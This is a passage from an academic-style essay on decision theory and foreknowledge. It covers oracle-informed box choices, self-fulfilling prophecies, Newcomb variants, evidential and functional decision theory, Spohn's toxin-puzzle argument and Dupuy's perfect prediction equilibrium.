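With the third oracle, foreknowledge does come with the best outcome, but only because the oracle has told her where the money is. A friend who had looked in the boxes could have helped her just as much by telling her where it was.

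Even the third oracle does not always guarantee the best outcome. Suppose a bomb that would cost her $1,000 replaces one of the empty boxes, and she has to open something. The oracle could then truthfully tell her that she will open the box with the money or that she will open the empty one, since she would do as predicted in either case. If it picked between these predictions at random, she would get nothing half the time.

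### Prophecy loops

If the third oracle sees the future, the woman opens box 2 because of its report, and it makes the report because she opens box 2. Rennick (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, studies causal loops of this kind, in which each event helps cause the next and the last helps cause the first. A prophecy can also fulfil itself without a loop. In one of Rennick's examples, a fortune-teller predicts that a man will be wearing red shoes when he meets his true love, so he wears red shoes every day. His shoes had no influence on the prediction. Similarly, if the third oracle calculated the woman's response from what it knew of her beliefs, its report would cause her act, but not the reverse.

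Loops can seem to contain information that comes from nowhere. Rennick cites Lewis's view that every event in a loop has a cause but the loop as a whole may have no explanation, and that this is no stranger than the unexplained decay of an atom. Hanley thinks it is a mistake to ask where the information originally came from, because a loop has no beginning. The box loop is less puzzling than most, since there is a reason it goes through box 2. The money is there, and the woman would have defied a report that she would open an empty box.

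In another of Rennick's examples, Billy is a contestant in a game like Newcomb's problem and has always intended to take both boxes. The predictor has seen the future and tells him that he will take one. He takes one because he now knows he will. This is a bad reason, but he has a better one if the predictor filled the opaque box according to what she saw, since CDT then recommends taking one box. If somebody else had filled it on ordinary evidence, CDT would recommend taking both, so nobody could truthfully tell Billy that he would take one if he followed CDT.

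### Trying to make a prophecy false

In many stories, people bring about a prophecy by trying to prevent it. Oedipus, for example, hears that he will kill his father and marry his mother, and his efforts to avoid this lead him to do both. Such stories seem to contradict the weak requirement, since Oedipus foresees acts that he desperately wants to avoid. But Rennick notes that Oedipus is not certain of the prophecy, because he expects it to come true unless he acts to prevent it. He also does not know who his parents are, so when he meets his father he does not realize that the prophecy is about this man.

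Rennick also mentions Somerset Maugham's story of Death and Samarra, in which a merchant's servant meets Death in Baghdad, mistakes her gesture for a threat, and flees to Samarra. Death was only surprised to see him in Baghdad, because she had an appointment with him that night in Samarra. The servant expects Samarra to be safe, so given his credences, going there is his best option. If he had known about the appointment, he would have had good reason to stay away.

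An agent who knows exactly what she is going to do, and would rather not do it, is harder to explain. Something has to go wrong between her choice and her act. Rennick compares such cases with "bilking" in discussions of time travel, where somebody who has seen the effect of a later act tries to prevent the act. One failure could be an ordinary accident, but repeated failures would need a series of coincidences. Suppose the agent tries to avoid opening a certain box but opens it by mistake once in every hundred attempts. If somebody with no knowledge of the future predicted on five occasions that she would open it, the chance that all five predictions were right would be one in ten billion.

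Rennick replies that if such accidents are improbable, they will also be rare. Most prophecy loops would then involve people who willingly do what they have heard they will do, which takes no unusual coincidence. As she notes, Nicholas Smith's *Bananas enough for time travel?* (1997) contains a similar argument. An oracle's reports are effects of what happens, so it would tell the woman that she was going to open the wrong box only when she was in fact going to slip, which would be rare. If the woman received many such reports and they all came true, it would be more reasonable to suspect that the other boxes were locked, or that she was not choosing by expected utility, than to believe that she had slipped every time.

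## Irrational agents and other decision theories

The derivation of the weak requirement assumes that the agent chooses by expected utility. A woman who keeps opening the wrong box after hearing that she will do so may not be choosing that way. Without the assumption, an agent can foreknow an act that she has every reason to avoid, and under some rivals to CDT she can foreknow it without being irrational by her own standards.

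### Knowing that one will choose badly

Gallow's first case involves no oracle. He has an important meeting in the morning, which matters more to him than staying in bed, but he knows he will sleep in. He tells himself that the meeting was his only reason to get up, so now that he knows he will miss it, he has no reason left. This is bad reasoning, because he knows he will miss the meeting only because he knows he will sleep in, and he would not have that knowledge if he got up.

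In Gallow's version with an oracle, an agent can take $1 or $100, and the oracle says that she will take the $1. This does not change what she wants or what she expects to get from either choice. Taking the $100 is still worth $99 more, so it is still the rational choice. Suppose she takes the $1 anyway. The oracle knew that she would, and people can learn things by believing someone who knows them. So she knew in advance that she would choose irrationally. Gallow asks why this should be any more problematic than knowing that one will sleep in.

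Nothing here conflicts with the derivation, which shows only that nobody who maximizes expected utility can foreknow taking the $1. The requirement also loosens gradually as agents become less careful. Suppose an agent sometimes settles for less than the best, but never gives up more than t in expected utility. If she foreknows that she will do a*, then for every deviation b

U(b) ≤ U(a*) + t

The woman with the three boxes gives up $50 by opening a box she knows to be empty, so she could foreknow doing that if t were at least 50. For her to foreknow taking $1 instead of $100, t would have to be at least 99.

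Deliberation can destroy this kind of foreknowledge, because every sign that the agent is about to take the $100 is evidence against the report. Gallow concludes that she should not assume the report is true while she decides. An agent who has heard that a coin will land tails, however, can rely on that report throughout her deliberation, because deciding not to bet gives her no evidence against it.

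How far the agent believes the report in the first place depends on her opinion of herself. Suppose the oracle reports her choice correctly 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice she makes. If she already thought there was one chance in ten that she would take the $1, her credence after the report is

0.1 × 0.99 / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92

If she thought the chance was only one in 10,000, the same calculation would give about 0.01, and she should conclude that the oracle has made one of its rare mistakes. An agent who is certain that she will choose rationally and that the oracle never errs has contradictory beliefs as soon as it predicts an irrational choice. So only someone who thinks herself capable of choosing badly can foreknow that she will. Gallow's account of how she loses this knowledge also fits better if she is nearly certain of the report than if her credence in it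 is 1, because conditioning on new evidence never lowers a credence of 1.

### The future medical test

Stern's smoker has heard that a medical test will find her lungs blackened, and she also has to decide what to take for granted. Stern concludes that she should enjoy the cigarette. Gallow objects by imagining a friend in her place who hears the report, smokes, gets black lungs and dies of cancer. Anyone watching could see that smoking killed him and that he would have lived if he had refrained.

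Suppose the cigarette is worth 1, black lungs are worth −50, and smoking always blackens the lungs and nothing else does. The table gives the value of each act after two possible reports. Under Stern's rule, the agent keeps the foreseen state of her lungs fixed when she values an act.

| Report | CDT: smoke | CDT: refrain | Stern's rule: smoke | Stern's rule: refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her lungs will be black | −49 | 0 | −49 | −50 |
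| Her lungs will be clear | −49 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent who follows CDT refrains from smoking after either report, so the oracle can truthfully tell her only that her lungs will be clear. An agent who follows Stern's rule smokes after either report, so the oracle can truthfully tell her only that they will be black. An agent's rule therefore affects which news she can receive as well as how she responds to it, and Stern's rule leaves her with the worse news. Gallow acknowledges adding to Stern's case the assumption that smoking is the only likely cause of black lungs. But Stern's rule recommends smoking with or without this assumption.

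Stern also considers a version in which a rare genetic condition blackens the lungs of people who do not smoke. Suppose one person in a hundred has it. If the agent is certain that she will smoke, smoking is worth −49 and refraining is worth −0.5, because her lungs would probably have stayed clear. If she is certain that she will refrain, she must have the condition, so refraining is worth −50 and smoking is worth −49. So under CDT she prefers whichever act she is certain she will not perform, like the traveller avoiding Death. The two acts tie when her credence that she will smoke is about 2 per cent.

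### Evidential decision theory

Reams remarked that his principle generally holds under other decision theories too. This is nearly trivial if each theory supplies its own measure of value. Let W(a) be the value that a theory assigns to act a after the report. If the agent always performs an act with the highest value, then W(b) is never greater than W(a*) for any deviation b. But which acts pass the test depends on how the theory measures value, and the test can be applied only if the theory gives every deviation a value.

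Standard EDT assigns no value to deviating from a foreknown action, since the agent gives every deviation a probability of zero. To use the requirement, an evidentialist has to extend the theory, for instance by starting with a small doubt about the oracle and letting it shrink. In No Difference, both boxes contain $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take Lefty, and $10 if the predictor expected Righty. Suppose the oracle says she will take Righty, and she slightly doubts the oracle but not the predictor. Taking Lefty would then be evidence that each box holds $100, so Lefty is worth $100 to her and Righty only $10. Under this extended EDT, she can foreknow that she will take Lefty but not Righty, whereas under CDT she could foreknow either.

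In Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist can foreknow that she will take one box, because taking both would be evidence that the opaque box is empty. If the oracle adds that she will find the million, whether she can believe the report depends on how she thinks it might be wrong. If she thinks it could be wrong only about her act and never about the money, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000, so she takes both and the report is false. But if she would disregard a false report on both points, taking both is worth only $11,000, and she can believe the report and make it true.

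News about the outcome alone can also mislead an evidentialist. In a case from Frank Arntzenius (2008), the Yankees win 90 per cent of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, an oracle tells her whether she will win her bet. The Red Sox bet pays more if she will win and costs less if she will lose. The evidentialist therefore always backs the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average, when backing the Yankees would have gained her 70 cents.

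Now suppose the oracle also names the bet, saying that she will back the Red Sox and lose. She can infer that the Yankees will win. Under CDT, she keeps the result of the game fixed, so backing the Yankees is worth $1 to her and she switches. She can therefore never foreknow both which bet she will make and that she will lose it. An evidentialist can avoid switching only if she would take a bet on the Yankees as evidence that the oracle was wrong about the game.

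### Choosing a policy

Some theories evaluate a whole policy, meaning a plan for what to do in each situation the agent might face. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes functional decision theory (FDT), which says that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. She therefore considers what would follow if every instance of the function, including one in a predictor's model of her, gave the same output.

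The transparent Newcomb problem shows how this affects foreknowledge. It is like the original except that the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. Suppose the predictor never errs and puts $1,000,000 in the first box if and only if she would take only that box if she saw the money in it. If she sees the million, she can therefore infer that she will leave the $1,000 in the other box. An agent who follows CDT would take both boxes if she saw the million, to gain the extra $1,000, so she never sees it.

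Under FDT, she takes one box. As *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains, when such an agent imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines a different prediction, which would have left her with only $1,000. The policy of taking one box when the first is full is worth $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for taking both. An oracle could tell her that she will find the million and take only that box, and she would do so. Deviating would raise her causal expected utility by $1,000, so the act fails even the weak requirement. It passes when she compares policies, because she makes that comparison without updating on what she has seen.

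The predictor does not need to be perfect. Suppose it is right with probability q about what she would do if the box were full, and that she takes both boxes whenever the first is empty. Her two policies are then worth

One box if full: 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

Both if full: 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q)

The first is better if q is greater than about 0.5003. The predictor has to do only slightly better than chance.

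*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that an updateless version of CDT would also take one box here. The agent chooses a policy without conditioning on what she observes, and her policy affects the prediction. She would still defect against her psychological twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because her policy does not cause his. An FDT agent treats her twin's policy as a logical consequence of her own, so she compares a payoff of 2 for joint cooperation with 1 for joint defection, and therefore cooperates. She can know in advance that they will both cooperate, even though either would get 6 by defecting alone.

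Choosing by policy can also rule out futures that CDT allows. In the case where one of the three boxes holds a $1,000 bomb and the woman has to open one, an oracle can truthfully tell her either that she will find the money or that she will open the empty box. If it picks between these reports at random, she gets $50 on average under CDT. If her policy is to open a different box whenever she hears that hers will be empty, the oracle can't truthfully make that report, so it has to tell her that she will find the money, and she gets $100.

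Her policy works like a threat that she never has to carry out. It becomes risky if the oracle might still tell her that she will open the empty box, since the other boxes are worth −$450 on average. If the chance of such a mistake is e, the policy is worth 100(1 − e) − 450e dollars, which is more than $50 when e is less than 1/11. A CDT agent might wish beforehand that she could bind herself to the policy, but once she hears the report she has no reason to carry it out.

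FDT has its own difficulty with deviations. To calculate the value of taking both boxes, the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output that it does not have. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* says that this would need something like a formal theory of logical causality. The program in the five-and-ten problem went wrong at the same step, when it drew conclusions from the false supposition that it would take the $10.

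### Deciding before the prediction

Wolfgang Spohn, who argued in 1977 that people have no credences about their own present options, also defended taking both boxes for many years. He changed his mind in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012), which argues that CDT itself recommends taking one. His argument depends on distinguishing an act from the decision that leads to it. He uses "decision" to mean a state of mind, made up of beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention. He calls a model reflexive if it includes this state as a cause of the act.

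He explains the idea with Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will detect whether she intends to drink it, and she gets the money whether or not she does. By noon, the scanner has already given its result, so drinking can only make her ill. If she foresees this, it is hard to see how she can intend to drink.

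Spohn replies that the scientist asked her for an early decision. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's result and her drinking. If the illness is as bad for her as losing $1,000, deciding to drink is worth $9,000 and deciding not to is worth nothing, so CDT recommends deciding to drink. In Spohn's strong sense of "decide", someone who has decided also intends not to reconsider, so at noon she drinks without thinking about it again.

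Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. The agent may decide before the prediction is made, and her decision can then cause both the prediction and the act. In that case, deciding on one box has a much higher causal expected utility than deciding on both. The philosopher Ellery Eells had suggested a different structure, in which some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision. An agent who is aware of her own decision then learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, and she should take both boxes.

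The weak requirement still holds for his agent if we apply it at the time she decides. An oracle can tell her that she will drink the toxin, because no other decision looks better to her before midnight. If she were going to reconsider at noon, she would not drink it, and the oracle could not truthfully have said that she would.

The argument is less convincing for Newcomb's problem, because the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. If her deliberation only uncovers an old commitment, the million results from that commitment and not from anything she can still decide. If she has no such commitment, a new decision comes too late to affect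 the prediction.

### When the prediction would have been different

Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed a more radical change in 2000. In what he called occurring time, people reason as if the past is fixed and the future is open. In projected time, they take the future as fixed and reason about how people in the past would have anticipated it. *The Significance of Information in Quantum Theory* describes projected time as a loop. Causes still run only from past to future, but if the future were different, the past would have been different too. A future is consistent if people in the past expect it and their actions, given that expectation, bring it about.

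*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) applies this idea to games in which players take turns and can see all earlier moves. In one of these games, Peter moves first and can either end the game, which gives both players 0, or cooperate. If he cooperates, Mary can also cooperate, which gives them 1 each, or take 2 for herself and leave him with −1.

Under CDT, Mary takes the 2 if she gets a turn, since nothing she does can affect Peter's earlier move. Peter expects this and ends the game. If an oracle told both players how the game would go, the only report they could both believe and fulfil would be that Peter ends it.

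With perfect prediction, the players rule out futures one at a time. If Mary were going to take the 2, Peter would have foreseen it and ended the game, because he would rather get 0 than lose 1. Mary would then never have had a turn, so that future is impossible, and both players know it. Peter is left with a choice between 0 and 1, so he cooperates, and then Mary does too.

| Future | Payoffs (Peter, Mary) | Consistent under CDT? | Consistent with perfect prediction? |
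|---|---|---|---|
| Peter ends the game | 0, 0 | Yes | No, because he would get 1 by cooperating |
| Peter cooperates and Mary takes the 2 | −1, 2 | No, because he would end the game | No, because he would end the game |
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | No, because she would take the 2 | Yes |

*Contingent Free Choice* (2019) calls the surviving outcome the only one "immune to its prediction". The players can know this outcome in advance and will still play towards it, as the weak requirement also demands. The two approaches differ over what Mary would get by deviating. Under CDT she would get 2, while with perfect prediction she would get 0, because Peter would have ended the game.

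Fourny and colleagues prove that every finite game of this kind has exactly one such outcome, and that no other outcome is better for both players. They assume that players are never indifferent between two outcomes, so the weak and strict requirements are equivalent. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) reports a weaker result for games specified only by each player's strategies and payoffs, which have at most one such outcome and sometimes none.

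Mary's reasoning is hard to accept once it is her turn. She can see that Peter has cooperated, and she would get the 2 if she took it. Fourny and colleagues reply that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and people who take one are both rational, but make different assumptions about whether the past would have been different had they chosen differently. Fourny and colleagues do not claim that Mary can change what Peter did. But if she supposes that he would have ended the game had she been going to take the 2, she is no longer evaluating a choice she could make on her turn. It seems better to say that she gains from being someone who would not take the 2, as an agent with a good policy does in the transparent Newcomb problem.

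Letting the prediction vary makes no difference to the woman with the three boxes, because the location of the money does not depend on what the oracle says. Dupuy's proposal matters only when somebody has acted on the prediction, as Peter has, or as the predictor has by filling the boxes.

### Chance and crystal balls

Spencer (2018), in *No Crystal Balls*, argues that one kind of foreknowledge is impossible because there can be no crystal balls. He uses "crystal ball" for anything in the present that carries information about parts of the future that are not yet determined. It could be an arrangement of tea leaves or the brain of a time traveller. Many philosophers think that such things are possible, even if none exist.

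Gallow says Spencer takes this position to protect CDT from apparent counterexamples, such as the bet in Foreknown Loss. On Spencer's view, if the agent knows the coin will land tails, its chance of landing heads is zero. Gallow instead leaves the chance at 50 per cent and changes only the agent's credence.

The disagreement also matters for foreknowledge of acts. Suppose that before the oracle speaks, the woman has a one-in-three chance of opening each box. If knowing that she will open box 1 raises her chance of opening it to 1, as Spencer's view of the coin suggests, then her chance of opening box 2 is 0. Lewis's version of CDT uses the chance of each result conditional on the act, and the ratio formula now gives 0/0 for box 2. Lewis's version would then have the same problem with chances that EDT has with credences. Gallow's version avoids this problem because the woman can work out what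 is in box 2 from where the money is, whatever her chance of opening that box.

Someone who agrees with Spencer can still accept the weak requirement. He rules out news of an undetermined future, but the woman's choice might already be determined. An oracle could then report it without being a crystal ball in his sense. Even if her choice isn't determined, she might be certain of an oracle's report because she wrongly believes that crystal balls exist. If she follows CDT and the oracle tells her that she will open an empty box when another might hold the money, she will still open a different one.
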